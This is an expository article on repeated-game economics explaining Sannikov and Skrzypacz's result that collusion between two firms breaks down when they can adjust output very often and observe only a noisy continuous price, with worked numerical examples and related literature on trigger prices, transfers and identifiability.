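# Why collusion fails when firms act quickly on continuous, noisy information

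## Secret output, noisy prices and the threat of a price war

Rival firms collude when they keep prices above the competitive level, often by holding back output, and so earn more than they would if each pursued its own short-term interest. Firms that agree to do this form a cartel. Firms can also collude tacitly, without communicating, and Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) note in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* that the prices and quantities may look much the same as under a cartel. Competition law usually bans explicit collusion, so no court will enforce a cartel's agreement. Collusion therefore lasts only if each firm finds it in its own interest to keep colluding. Economists use the theory of repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice again and again, to study when that is possible.

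In *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007) proved that two firms selling the same good cannot sustain collusion if they can change their output very often and their only information about each other's conduct is a noisy, continuously moving price. This is surprising because fast reactions should help a cartel, since a firm that cheats gains less if its rival retaliates tomorrow rather than next year. That reasoning is sound when firms can see what their rivals produce, but it can fail when they cannot.

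### Why each member wants to cheat

Two firms, A and B, sell the same good. Each decides how much to produce, and the price is then 1 − Q, where Q is their total output. Production costs nothing, so a firm's profit is its output times the price. This is a simple case of the Cournot duopoly, the standard model of two firms that compete on quantity.

If B produces q, firm A earns the most by producing (1 − q)/2, which is A's best response to B. Both firms are best-responding only when each produces 1/3, which gives a price of 1/3. Economists call this the Cournot-Nash outcome, or the one-shot equilibrium, since firms that ignore the future will choose it, and it is the benchmark for "no collusion". A monopolist would produce 1/2 in total and sell at 1/2. Two firms that split this output produce 1/4 each and earn more than in the one-shot equilibrium, but each could earn even more by producing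 3/8, its best response, while the other stays at 1/4.

| | A's output | B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot equilibrium | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 (0.111) | 1/9 (0.111) |
| Both collude | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 (0.125) | 1/8 (0.125) |
| A cheats, B colludes | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 9/64 (0.141) | 3/32 (0.094) |

Starting from the collusive outputs, A profits from producing a little more because it sells the extra units at a price of about 1/2 each and bears only half of the loss from the lower price on existing output. B, which produces the other half of that output, bears the rest. If A raises its output to 3/8, its profit rises by 1/64 and B's falls by twice as much. Collusion raises each firm's profit by a modest 12.5 percent over the one-shot equilibrium, and cheating on a colluding partner raises it by another 12.5 percent until the partner reacts.

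### When firms can see each other's output

If the two firms met only once, they would end up at 1/3 each. When they meet repeatedly, cheating today can have consequences tomorrow, which matter less the more the firms discount future profit. A firm with discount factor δ values a dollar of next-period profit at δ dollars now.

The simplest threat goes back to Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*: both firms collude until someone cheats, and then they return to Cournot output for good. A firm that cheats earns 9/64 for one period and 1/9 in every period after that. Scale the profits so that a constant stream of 1/8 counts as 1/8, and cheating does not pay if

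1/8 ≥ (1 − δ) × 9/64 + δ × 1/9,

which works out at δ ≥ 9/17, or about 0.53.

Firms need less patience to sustain collusion when the threatened punishment is harsher. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a course chapter on implicit cartels, describes a "carrot and stick" scheme in which both firms respond to any deviation by flooding the market for one period. In the chapter's example, each firm would produce 1, the price would drop to zero, and the firms would then return to colluding. If a firm refused to take part in the punishment, it would be repeated in the next period. With this threat, the firms can sustain the monopoly price at any δ above 1/8. In this context, economists use "price war" to mean a phase of high output and low profit that deters cheating.

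The discount factor δ depends on the period length Δ, the time a firm must wait before it can change its output. It also depends on r, the interest rate at which firms discount future profit. A small Δ means flexible production, and a low r means patient firms. Since δ = e^(−rΔ), shorter periods push δ towards 1. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, Friedman's threat sustains the monopoly price for any period shorter than about 6.4 years. If firms set output once a year, a firm that cheats loses about 8 times as much from the end of collusion as it gains in the year of cheating. If they set output daily, it loses more than 3,000 times as much as it gains, because it profits from cheating for only one day before the permanent loss begins.

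Ivaldi and colleagues likewise conclude that firms that set prices can collude more easily when they interact and adjust prices frequently. They give the example of the US government, which has bought vaccines in bulk to make collusion harder. Bulk buying makes auctions larger and less frequent, so a firm gains more by undercutting its rivals, and the rivals must wait longer to retaliate.

### Telling a cheat from bad luck

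All of this assumes that firms detect cheating. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) treated secret cheating as the normal case. He argued that a member that secretly breaks the agreement earns more than one that keeps it, so every cartel has to police its members, and how well it can do so depends on its information. A cartel that detects price-cutting slowly or incompletely must settle for prices not much above the competitive level, where the temptation to cheat is small.

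In Stigler's model, firms set prices and can offer secret discounts. Rivals can't see the discounts, but they may notice their customers leaving. Customers also leave for other reasons, so a firm has to decide how many departures to treat as evidence of cheating. Stigler set the threshold at a loss one standard deviation above average, coupled with a similarly unusual gain by one particular rival, and then calculated how much business a price-cutter could take without reaching it. With two sellers and customers who return 95 percent of the time, that amount is 6.9 percent of average sales if there are 20 buyers and 1.5 percent if there are 400. This percentage is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of buyers, because chance departures average out over a larger group.

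The commentary *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) illustrates the idea with a dice game. Suppose a player should lose 15 rounds in 50 by chance but loses 20. That is suspicious but not conclusive. If the player loses 40 in 100, or 400 in 1,000, the losing rate is still 40 percent, but the evidence that the die is unfair is much stronger. Losing 20 in 50 is about one and a half standard deviations above the number expected by chance, while losing 400 in 1,000 is almost seven. Evidence of cheating grows with the number of observations, so it matters how long a cartel can wait before it has to decide whether someone has cheated.

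Stigler also saw ways to deal with secret price cuts. Firms have no reason to make them if the members of the cartel can inspect one another's output and compensate those who fall short of their quotas. He thought fixing market shares was probably the most efficient remedy, though it leaves traces in the records that antitrust authorities can find. Sealed bids also expose cheating if they are opened in public with each bidder's name and price. Collusion is harder to enforce when firms have only circumstantial evidence of cheating.

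Suppose that neither firm in the running example sees the other's output. Both see the price, which now equals 1 − Q plus a random demand shock. Economists call this imperfect public monitoring. The price averages 0.5 when both firms collude and 0.375 when one of them cheats by producing 3/8. A price of 0.4 could therefore result from weak demand while both firms collude, or from cheating while demand is normal. If the firms treated such a price as proof of cheating and carried out Friedman's threat, the first stretch of bad luck would end their collusion permanently. If they ignored it, each could cheat and blame weak demand.

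### Price wars without a culprit

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed that firms can avoid both of these failures. The firms fix a trigger price in advance and restrict output as long as the market price stays above it. When the price falls below it, for whatever reason, they all return to Cournot output for a set number of periods and then resume colluding. A firm that overproduces earns more today but raises the chance that the price will fall below the trigger. The firms choose the trigger and the length of the punishment so that the extra profit and the extra risk exactly balance. No firm cheats in this equilibrium, but weak demand sometimes pushes the price below the trigger and starts a price war. The firms fight it even though they know no rival cheated, because if they let low prices go unpunished, every firm would have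 a reason to overproduce from then on.

A punishment that begins although nobody has cheated is a false alarm, or type I error. Every price war in Green and Porter's equilibrium is a false alarm. These wars reduce the cartel's profits, but the threat of them keeps firms from cheating. Green and Porter give the example of an industry with weekly prices in which the price crosses the trigger in 2.5 percent of normal weeks and each war then lasts ten weeks. The industry has about one war a year and colludes four-fifths of the time, so in the long run it keeps roughly four-fifths of the gain from collusion.

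In the running example, a firm that produces 3/8 for a week gains 1/64 of a week's profit flow. For the same threat of a ten-week war to outweigh that gain, the extra output must raise the chance of a war from 2.5 percent to about 17 percent. That is a minimum, because the firms also have to deter smaller amounts of cheating that shift the price less. The noise determines whether the price is informative enough to meet this requirement. Green and Porter note that the best trigger-price cartel generally produces more than the monopoly output even in good times. It gives up some profit to reduce the temptation to cheat, which makes wars rarer or shorter.

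Green and Porter's punishment, a fixed spell of Cournot output, is only one possibility. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, found the form of the best symmetric scheme, meaning the best of those in which the firms always behave alike. It needs only two output levels and two sets of prices. In the collusive regime the firms produce the low quantity, and they switch to a price war if the price is in the first set. In the price-war regime they produce the high quantity, and they return to collusion if the price is in the second set. At each date the current regime and the latest price are all the firms need to choose their next output.

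The war is also fiercer than a return to Cournot competition. Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain that firms strongly overproduce during it because very low prices make a return to collusion more likely. The firms do best to reserve the harshest available punishment for the prices that most strongly suggest cheating and to do nothing otherwise, rather than increase the punishment gradually as prices fall. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), Pearce explains that a milder punishment has to apply to a wider range of prices to deter the same cheating, and a wider range is worse at separating good behaviour from bad. In *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990) extended this all-or-nothing feature, which they call the "bang-bang" property, to a much broader class of games.

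### What Sannikov and Skrzypacz proved

Green and Porter treat the length of a period as given. Sannikov and Skrzypacz asked what happens to the best cartel as firms become able to move faster, so they had to specify how much a firm learns in a period of length Δ.

Their assumption is easiest to see with price quotes. Suppose the market quotes a price every second, and the quotes scatter independently around 1 − Q with variance σ². A firm that holds its output fixed for Δ seconds can average the quotes from that period. The average has mean 1 − Q and variance σ²/Δ, so σ measures how noisy the market is, and a shorter period gives a noisier average. In their numerical example, σ is 0.03 with time measured in years. The yearly average price then has a standard deviation of 0.03, while the daily average has one of about 0.57, which is more than the monopoly price. A rival who raises output from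 1/4 to 3/8 lowers the expected price by 0.125. That drop is more than four standard deviations of the yearly average, but less than a quarter of a standard deviation of the daily average.

A strategy in this game specifies what a firm will produce after anything that might happen. Sannikov and Skrzypacz concentrate on public strategies, in which a firm's output depends only on past prices, which both firms have seen, and not on its own past output, which its rival can't see. An equilibrium is a pair of these strategies from which neither firm can gain by departing, whatever the past prices.

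Now let Δ shrink towards zero while r and σ stay where they are. The theorem is that the highest average profit the firms can sustain in any such equilibrium converges to the profit of the one-shot equilibrium. In the running example, 1/8 slips out of reach and so does everything else noticeably above 1/9. Three conditions on the market produce this result:

1. Information arrives continuously and with noise, and never as a sudden event.
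2. Firms can change their output quickly in response to it.
3. The price depends only on total output, so that extra production by A moves it exactly as extra production by B would.

The theorem rules out the two-regime schemes of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti. It also rules out arrangements that treat the firms differently, such as letting them take turns as monopolist, and arrangements in which one firm pays the other when prices are low.

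Sannikov and Skrzypacz also study a version of the market in which prices move gradually from one moment to the next. Collusion is impossible in this version if the firms act frequently enough, even though they can tell whether it is working. Sannikov and Skrzypacz plot two price paths, one with the firms at Cournot output and one with the firms splitting the monopoly quantity, and the price level alone is enough to tell them apart at any moment.

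The theorem is also consistent with Green and Porter's model, in which firms hold output fixed for a given length of time. Sannikov and Skrzypacz find that for any fixed period length Δ, however short, sufficiently patient firms can come as close as they like to full collusion. But firms with a given interest rate cannot keep their collusive profits as Δ shrinks toward zero.

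## How frequent moves spoil the test for cheating

At the end of every period, the two firms in Sannikov and Skrzypacz's market must decide whether the price was low enough to start a price war. As the period length Δ shrinks, a firm's gain from cheating for one period falls in proportion to Δ, but the risk of a false alarm in that period falls only about as fast as √Δ. A year contains 1/Δ periods, so the gain from cheating per year stays the same while the number of false alarms per year grows without limit.

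The proof begins with symmetric schemes and needs a further argument for schemes that treat the firms differently.

### What one period of cheating gains and reveals

Suppose both firms in the running example produce 1/4 and firm A secretly raises its output to 3/8 for one period. Its profit flow rises by 1/64 during that period. As in the calculation for Friedman's threat, one period has weight 1 − δ, which is close to rΔ when periods are short. The gain is therefore worth about rΔ/64, so it halves when the period is half as long.

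The threat of a price war has to cancel this gain. A war can at worst cut A's profit to zero forever, because a firm can always guarantee itself zero by producing nothing. A can therefore lose at most v, the value of its place in the collusive scheme. If v is about 1/8, the extra output must raise the probability of a war by at least rΔ/8. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the required increase is 1.25 percentage points when firms set output once a year, and about one chance in 29,000 when they set it daily.

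So the threat needs to respond only very slightly to one day of cheating, but the evidence from one day is also weak. A's extra output lowers the expected price by 0.125, a shift of 0.125 × √Δ/σ standard deviations of the average price. Setting output daily instead of yearly divides the gain from cheating by 365 but divides this shift by only about 19.

The evidence weakens more slowly than the temptation to cheat, which on its own would help the cartel. But the firms also have to account for the price wars that the test starts when nobody has cheated, and how often these happen depends on where the firms draw the line between an acceptable price and a suspicious one.

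### The best test is a price cutoff

The firms want a rule that deters cheating with as few false alarms as possible. Let g(x) be the probability density of the price x when both firms keep to the agreement, and g′(x) the density when one of them cheats. Adding x to the list of prices that start a war adds g(x) in false alarms. It also adds g′(x) − g(x) in deterrence, the amount by which cheating raises the chance of landing on that price.

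The firms should first punish the prices that offer the most deterrence per false alarm, those with the highest ratio g′(x)/g(x). With normally distributed noise, this ratio rises steadily as the price falls, so the firms should punish the lowest prices first and add higher ones only until the threat is strong enough. The result is a single cutoff c, with the harshest available punishment at or below it and none above it.

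Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove this in their Lemma 3 for any single deviation the firms want to deter. They also show that the cutoff lies below the midpoint between the two expected prices. In the running example, the expected price is 0.5 under collusion and 0.375 under cheating, so the midpoint is 0.4375. A price of 0.4375 is equally likely in both cases, so starting a war at that price would sometimes punish firms that had not cheated and would not deter cheating.

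### Why false alarms multiply

Write the cutoff as z standard deviations below the expected collusive price. A larger z means that the firms demand stronger evidence before they fight. With short periods, cheating slides the bell curve of prices to the left by only a small fraction of a standard deviation. The probability of a price below the cutoff then rises by about

(shift in standard deviations) × φ(z),

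where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. The shift is proportional to √Δ and the required rise in probability is proportional to Δ. The height φ(z) therefore has to be proportional to √Δ.

As periods get shorter, the height of the bell curve at the cutoff can fall, so the firms can move the cutoff further into the tail and demand stronger evidence. But the curve drops so steeply there that the cutoff has to move only a little. If the required height falls by a factor of 100, from 0.01 to 0.0001, z rises only from about 2.7 to about 4.1.

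The probability of a false alarm is the area under the curve beyond z, which is roughly φ(z)/z far out in the tail. The numerator falls like √Δ and the denominator rises slowly, so the false-alarm probability shrinks only slightly faster than √Δ. Lemma 2 shows that, for any ε > 0, it shrinks more slowly than Δ^(0.5+ε).

To prove the lemma, Sannikov and Skrzypacz fit a rectangle under the tail of the curve. One side is at the point where the curve has the height that deterrence requires, and the other is α times as far from the mean, with α slightly above 1. Because the rectangle fits under the tail, its area is a lower bound on the false-alarm probability. This area shrinks no faster than Δ^(α²/2), and α can be as close to 1 as they like.

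The firms run the test 1/Δ times a year. If each test gives a false alarm with a probability of about √Δ, the number of false alarms per year grows like 1/√Δ, so cutting the period to a quarter of its length roughly doubles it. Rahman's *The Power of Communication* makes the same comparison in terms of money. In each period, the cost of punishment is of order r√Δ and the benefit from colluding is of order rΔ, so the cost far exceeds the benefit when Δ is small.

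This happens because the noise is continuous. If the firms instead learned about cheating from rare, separate events, the false-alarm probability could shrink in proportion to Δ, as the gain from cheating does.

Firms also can't sustain collusion by punishing only extremely low prices. Such prices are strong evidence of cheating, and the evidence strengthens without limit as the price falls, so the firms would almost never punish by mistake. But as Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2010) explain in *The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions*, these prices are so rare, even when someone cheats, that only an enormous punishment would deter cheating. In a repeated game, the punishment can't exceed the future profit that a firm has to lose.

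### From false alarms to the theorem

Let each firm produce q in the collusive phase, so that its profit flow is q(1 − 2q), and let G(c) be the probability of a false alarm in one period. After each period the firms either go on colluding, with value v, or start a war. If a war leaves them with nothing, then

v = (1 − δ) × q(1 − 2q) + δ × (1 − G(c)) × v,

which for short periods gives approximately

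v = q(1 − 2q) × rΔ/(rΔ + G(c)).

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by Δ turns it into r/(r + λ), where λ is the number of false alarms per year. False alarms reduce the value of collusion exactly as a higher interest rate would. If λ equals r, the firms lose half the value of their collusive profit.

Proposition 1, the theorem for symmetric schemes, follows by contradiction. Suppose the firms could hold output below 1/3 by some fixed margin, however short the periods became. At any such output, a firm's best deviation would raise its profit flow by at least some fixed amount and lower the expected price by no more than some fixed amount. The gain sets the minimum deterrence, which is proportional to Δ. By Lemma 2, this much deterrence brings a false-alarm probability that becomes far larger than Δ as Δ shrinks. The loss from false alarms then exceeds anything the firms can gain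 by colluding during the period, so they can't reach the supposed value v. When periods are short enough, the firms can therefore sustain only outputs within the margin of 1/3. Since the margin can be arbitrarily small, the best profit converges to 1/9.

The proof shows that collusion disappears even under two assumptions that favor the cartel. The first is that the scheme has to deter only one form of cheating, the best response to the collusive output, although an equilibrium has to deter them all. The second is that firms can threaten each other with zero profit forever, although the worst equilibrium usually leaves them with more than that.

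The result also doesn't depend on average prices becoming wildly variable over short periods. In Sannikov and Skrzypacz's version with gradually moving prices, the noise in each period's price change shrinks to zero as Δ does. But the effect of cheating on the price shrinks faster, so the shift measured in standard deviations is again proportional to √Δ, and the same argument applies.

### How much profit survives in the numerical example

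The theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't show how short periods must be before a cartel suffers. Sannikov and Skrzypacz calculate lower and upper bounds on the best collusive profit in the running example's linear market, with an interest rate of 10 percent a year and σ = 0.03. They take a price war to mean a permanent return to Cournot output for the lower bound and zero profit forever for the upper bound.

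A simplified version of the upper bound needs only one more formula. Small increases in output are especially tempting, because the first extra units earn the most. At a collusive output of q, a firm that produces slightly more gains 1 − 3q per extra unit, which is 0.25 when q is 1/4. Each extra unit lowers the expected price by one unit and so raises the probability of a war by g(c), the density of the price at the cutoff. Small increases don't pay if

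rΔ(1 − 3q) ≤ v × g(c).

For any output q, this condition and the formula for v together determine the cutoff and the value, and we can then search for the q with the highest value. The table shows the results. Sannikov and Skrzypacz report the 0.113 bound for 100 moves a year. The other bounds and the false-alarm rates are rough calculations from the two formulas.

| How often firms set output | Standard deviation of the average price | Best output per firm | Upper bound on profit | Upper bound if both stay at 1/4 | False alarms per year if both stay at 1/4 |
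|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.123 | 0.123 | 0.002 |
| 100 times a year | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.113 | 0.105 | 0.019 |
| Daily | 0.57 | about 1/3 | about 1/9 (0.111) | 0.089 | 0.041 |

Full collusion would raise the firms' profit 12.5 percent above the one-shot level. If the firms moved once a year, they could keep most of that gain. With 100 moves a year, they can raise profit by at most 1.5 percent, and with daily moves they can raise it by almost nothing.

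If the firms set output daily and try to split the monopoly quantity, they have a false alarm about once in 24 years, which is too often for this to be worthwhile. Under this threat, the first false alarm ends all profit permanently, and collusion raises profit by only an eighth until then. At a 10 percent interest rate, splitting the monopoly quantity beats the one-shot equilibrium only if false alarms come less often than once in 80 years. A softer punishment would make each war less costly, but the firms would need to start wars more often to deter the same cheating.

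Aiming for less doesn't help much either. If the firms set output daily and each produces 0.32, just below the Cournot output of 1/3, their profit while they collude is 3.7 percent above the Cournot profit of 1/9. But the false alarms needed to keep them there cost about 4.4 percent of that profit, so they end up slightly worse off than if they had never colluded. If they set output hourly and each produces 1/4, the two formulas have no solution, so even the threat of losing everything can't keep them at the monopoly quantity.

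The simple model is also unrealistic over short periods. With daily moves and outputs of 1/4, the cutoff is a price of about −1.6, which no real market for chemicals would reach. Sannikov and Skrzypacz allow negative prices to keep the argument simple, and they show how to get the same result when prices can't go below zero.

### Why profit peaks at an intermediate period length

Shorter periods reduce what a firm gains from cheating before its rival can respond, but they also give the rival less information to act on. As the period length Δ rises from zero, collusive profit therefore first rises and then falls.

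Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain the rising part by comparing periods of length Δ with periods of length 2Δ. Suppose that firms with the short period fight whenever the average price in a period falls below the cutoff, so they run two separate tests over two periods. If output is instead fixed for the whole of 2Δ, a firm that cheats gains about twice as much but has to pass both tests. The same two tests therefore still deter cheating by about the right amount.

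Firms with the longer period can do better, though, by adding the two days' average prices together and starting a price war only if the sum is too low. Under the separate tests, one terrible day starts a war even if the next day is excellent. With the joint test, the good day can offset the bad one, and two fairly bad days can start a war even if each would have passed on its own. This uses the evidence better, because a firm that overproduces throughout the period lowers the price on both days.

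Suppose firms each produce 1/4 and now set output daily. Two separate daily tests give a false alarm in about 2.2 of every 10,000 two-day stretches. One joint test that deters small increases in output equally well gives a false alarm in about 1.6, more than a quarter fewer.

Lengthening the period helps collusion only up to a point. Once the price reliably shows what the firms did, extra precision removes few false alarms, but a firm that cheats still gains from each extra month before its rival reacts. The 6.4-year limit on Friedman's threat shows that periods can be too long even for firms that see each other's output.

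In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2012) constructed a smaller market in which both effects appear between Δ = 1 and Δ = 3. Each firm produces either 3 or 4 units, and the expected price is 12 minus total output. After a fixed cost, each firm expects a profit of 2 if both produce 3 and zero if both produce 4. A firm that produces 4 while its rival produces 3 expects a profit of 4. The average price over one unit of time has a standard deviation of 1.3, and the interest rate is again 10 percent per unit of time. If the price falls below the cutoff, both firms produce 4 forever.

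Let p be the probability that the price stays above the cutoff when both firms produce 3, and let p′ be the same probability when one of them cheats. Their incentive condition simplifies to

δ(2p − p′) ≥ 1.

The next table evaluates this condition at the cutoff that makes the left side as large as possible.

| Δ | δ | p | p′ | δ(2p − p′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.901 | 0.697 | 0.999 |
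| 2 | 0.819 | 0.881 | 0.537 | 1.003 |
| 3 | 0.741 | 0.882 | 0.442 | 0.980 |

At Δ = 1, a firm that cheats passes the test almost 70 percent of the time, and the firms can't deter cheating without fighting too many price wars by mistake. At Δ = 3, the test detects cheating more than half the time, but by then the cheating firm has earned three units of extra profit, and the punishment comes later. Collusion is possible only at Δ = 2, where Bigoni and colleagues find that it works for any cutoff between 4.758 and 5.060. The example shows that an intermediate period can be best, but the differences between the three cases are small, particularly at Δ = 1, where the condition for collusion fails by about a tenth of a percent.

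In this market, firms earn zero profit in the one-shot equilibrium, the same as under the worst possible punishment. The lower and upper bounds are therefore equal, so the calculation determines whether collusion is possible.

### Why the firms cannot simply wait and judge later

If a joint test is better than two separate ones, why don't fast-moving firms just behave like slow ones? They could agree to keep output fixed for a month, ignore the daily prices, and use only the monthly average to decide whether to start a price war. They would then act on the same information as firms that move monthly and, if both kept to the plan, earn the same profit.

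Sannikov and Skrzypacz consider the simplest version of this plan, in which firms that can move every period agree to judge each other by the average price over two periods and not to change their output in between. The plan fails because the firms see the first period's price before they choose their output for the second, and they react to it in three ways.

- A firm adjusts its output halfway through. After a high first price, a war is unlikely whatever happens next, so the firm produces more. After a low first price, it produces less to prevent the average from falling below the cutoff.
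- The firm also overproduces in the first period. It knows that it can repair the damage later by cutting back if the price turns out to be low.
- The firm expects its rival to cut back after a low price as well, since the rival also wants to avoid a war. It therefore overproduces even more in the first period, because it keeps all of the extra profit while the rival shares the cost of preventing the war.

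The daily example shows how strong the first of these reactions is. At the start of two days under the joint test, the probability of a mistaken war is about 1.6 in 10,000. If the first day's price is one standard deviation above its expected level, it drops to less than one in a billion. The threat practically disappears, so each firm would rather produce 3/8 than 1/4 on the second day. If the first price is two standard deviations below its expected level, the probability rises to about one in 1,000. The threat is then several times stronger than it needs to be to keep a firm at 1/4, so the firm prefers to produce less than that.

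But the decisive reaction is each firm's expectation that its rival will help to prevent the war. The other two only reflect the advantage of being able to respond to news, which can't hurt a single owner facing the two-period test, since it could always leave output unchanged halfway through. With two firms, A can overproduce today and leave B to pay part of the cost of cutting back tomorrow, and B can do the same to A, so both produce too much from the start.

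The same problem affects a plan that covers a month or a year. As the review date approaches, the firms learn more about whether they will pass, and each adjusts its output accordingly. Promising to ignore the interim prices doesn't help, because neither firm can see whether the other has kept its promise. The problem would not arise if nobody could see the prices until the review date, because the firms would have nothing to react to.

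Roy Radner had proposed plans of this sort in the 1980s. In his "review strategies," players assess each other's conduct over a long stretch and punish results that look statistically suspicious. Rahman argues that these don't solve the problem when everyone sees the same signal, since players who can't identify the culprit still have to punish everyone. He also notes that if a scheme punishes only an unbroken run of bad signals, a player who sees one good signal knows it is safe and no longer fears punishment.

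Rahman's own solution lets the firms see the prices but keeps them from working out how they are doing. In *The Dilemma of the Cypress and the Oak Tree* (Rahman 2014), a neutral mediator, which could be a machine, privately advises each player what to do. In the duopoly, the mediator usually recommends the collusive output but occasionally asks a firm to produce a little more or less. It combines the public price with these secret recommendations to keep a running score for each firm, and reveals the recommendations only at the end of a block of time, such as a week. A firm's score drifts neither up nor down while the firm follows the advice, but any departure pushes the score towards the punishment threshold.

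Because a firm doesn't know what the mediator has told its rival, it can't infer its own score from the price. It never learns that it is safe, so the threat lasts until the end of the block. Sufficiently patient firms can then come close to full collusion no matter how often they move. This is consistent with Sannikov and Skrzypacz's theorem, which concerns strategies that depend only on past prices, but it shows that the restriction matters.

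The mediator can build such a score only if the effect of a firm's extra output on the price varies suitably with the rival's output. Rahman shows that this is possible for a demand curve with constant elasticity, on which a one percent rise in output always lowers the price by the same percentage, provided that firms can't deviate by arbitrarily small amounts. He also notes that linear demand doesn't meet this condition. In the running example the price is 1 − Q, so an extra unit lowers the expected price by the same amount whatever the rival does, and the mediator can't use its secret recommendations to tell obedience from cheating.

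## Why side payments and taking turns do not rescue the cartel

A price war hurts both firms, so every false alarm reduces the cartel's total profit. Economists call this kind of punishment value burning. A transfer moves money or future profit from one firm to the other and leaves the total unchanged. If firm A paid firm B a fine after every suspicious price, A would lose money in a false alarm but B would gain the same amount, so the cartel's total profit would not fall however many false alarms there were.

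A could also compensate B without cash, by giving up market share next year or by waiting longer for its turn as monopolist. But Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that none of these arrangements rescues the cartel in their model, because the price depends only on total output, so a low price doesn't show which firm caused it.

### A fine for one firm is a reward for the other

Suppose both firms in the running example produce 1/4, and A must pay B a fine whenever the price falls below a cutoff. If A secretly raises its output to 3/8 for one period, it gains rΔ/64, as before. The firms can set the fine so that A's higher risk of paying it cancels this gain exactly.

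Now suppose B raises its output to 3/8 instead. The expected price falls by the same 0.125, and the fine becomes more likely by the same amount as when A cheats, but B receives the fine. B gains rΔ/64 from its extra sales and another rΔ/64 from the fine, so the rule that deters A doubles B's gain from cheating. If the rule made B pay the fine to A, A's gain from cheating would double.

A more elaborate rule might seem to avoid this, for example one in which A pays after very low prices and B pays after moderately low ones. To see why no such rule works, let A produce a and B produce b, with Q = a + b, and consider a small increase of ε by either firm. Let vA(x) and vB(x) be the future profits of the two firms after a price of x, including any cash that changes hands. As before, g is the density of prices when both firms keep to the agreement and g′ is the density when one of them cheats.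 Neither firm wants to produce the extra ε if

A: rΔ × ε(1 − Q − a − ε) ≤ ∫ vA(x) [g(x) − g′(x)] dx

B: rΔ × ε(1 − Q − b − ε) ≤ ∫ vB(x) [g(x) − g′(x)] dx.

The left side of each line is what the firm gains from selling more. The right side is the future profit it expects to lose because its extra output makes low prices more likely. The term g(x) − g′(x) is the same in both lines, since an extra unit has the same effect on the price whichever firm produces it. Adding the two lines gives

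rΔ × ε(2 − 3Q − 2ε) ≤ ∫ [vA(x) + vB(x)] [g(x) − g′(x)] dx.

A payment from A to B lowers vA(x) and raises vB(x) by the same amount, so it does not change the sum. This is true of every rule that links payments to prices.

If the firms use only transfers, vA(x) + vB(x) is the same at every price, so the right side is zero. The left side is positive for small ε whenever Q is below 2/3, so the firms have to produce at least 2/3 in total, the Cournot amount, however they divide it. Transfers alone therefore can't support any collusion in this market, even if periods are long.

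To produce less than 2/3, the firms must reduce their total future profit after some prices. Dividing the combined constraint by two gives the constraint for a symmetric cartel in which each firm produces Q/2, so the firms face the same statistical test as before, with the same false alarms.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove in Proposition 2 that even with asymmetric schemes, the highest total profit the firms can sustain converges to twice the one-shot profit as Δ shrinks. They do this by solving an easier problem, in which only the sum of the two constraints must hold and the firms can divide their future profit in any way they like. This easier problem is the symmetric problem multiplied by two, and collusion disappears in the symmetric problem. The upper bounds from the numerical example therefore still apply to the average profit per firm, even if the firms use asymmetric schemes or pay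 each other cash.

Corollary 1 extends the result to firms that can sign binding contracts about who pays whom at each price. The extension matters more for business partners than for cartels, because partners can often enforce such contracts.

### Taking turns as monopolist

Instead of sharing the market, the firms could take turns, with one producing the monopoly quantity of 1/2 while the other produces nothing. This removes one firm's reason to cheat, since the monopolist is already earning as much as it can. The idle firm still has a reason to cheat because it could earn 1/16 by producing 1/4.

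Suppose A is the monopolist and B is idle. The firms could discourage B from producing by letting A keep the monopoly longer whenever the price falls below a cutoff. Cheating would then delay B's own turn, and the firms would not need a price war.

But now A wants a low price. A can lower the price by producing slightly more than 1/2, which costs A almost nothing because profit barely changes near the output that maximizes it. A therefore overproduces to stay monopolist for longer. Ending A's turn early after a low price wouldn't solve this, because B would then overproduce to lower the price and get its turn sooner.

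The combined constraint explains why taking turns doesn't help. When both firms produce 1/4, each would gain 1/4 per unit from slightly raising its output. When A produces 1/2 and B produces nothing, A would gain zero per unit and B would gain 1/2. Taking turns therefore shifts all the temptation to the idle firm but leaves the total at 1/2.

### Why attribution matters

Attribution, which the technical literature calls identifiability, is the ability to tell from the signal which player cheated. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) gave the standard condition for it, pairwise full rank. This condition requires the signal to respond differently to cheating by different players and to different ways of cheating by the same player. When it holds, players can deter cheating with balanced transfers, and sufficiently patient players can do so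 with transfers of future profit at little cost to the group. The condition fails in Sannikov and Skrzypacz's duopoly because the price depends only on total output.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out that patient firms with a fixed period length can still collude by relying on price wars, even if they can't tell who cheated. The theorem therefore needs both parts of the argument: firms can't use transfers because they can't attribute cheating, and price wars fail because frequent moves cause too many false alarms.

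The same reasoning applies to two partners who share the profit from their joint work but can't observe each other's effort. A partner who works harder does all the extra work but receives only part of the extra profit, so each is tempted to do too little. If profit depends on total effort, the partners can't tell from low profit who slacked off, even if they see profit continuously. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that, under similar assumptions about costs, such partners can't do better than the one-shot equilibrium when they can adjust their effort very often.

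### Unlimited fines paid to an outsider

The firms could agree that both will pay a fine to a third party whenever the price is very low. Like a price war, the fine takes money from both firms, so they do not need to know which one cheated. But a price war can cost a firm at most its future profit, while a contract could in principle set a fine of any size.

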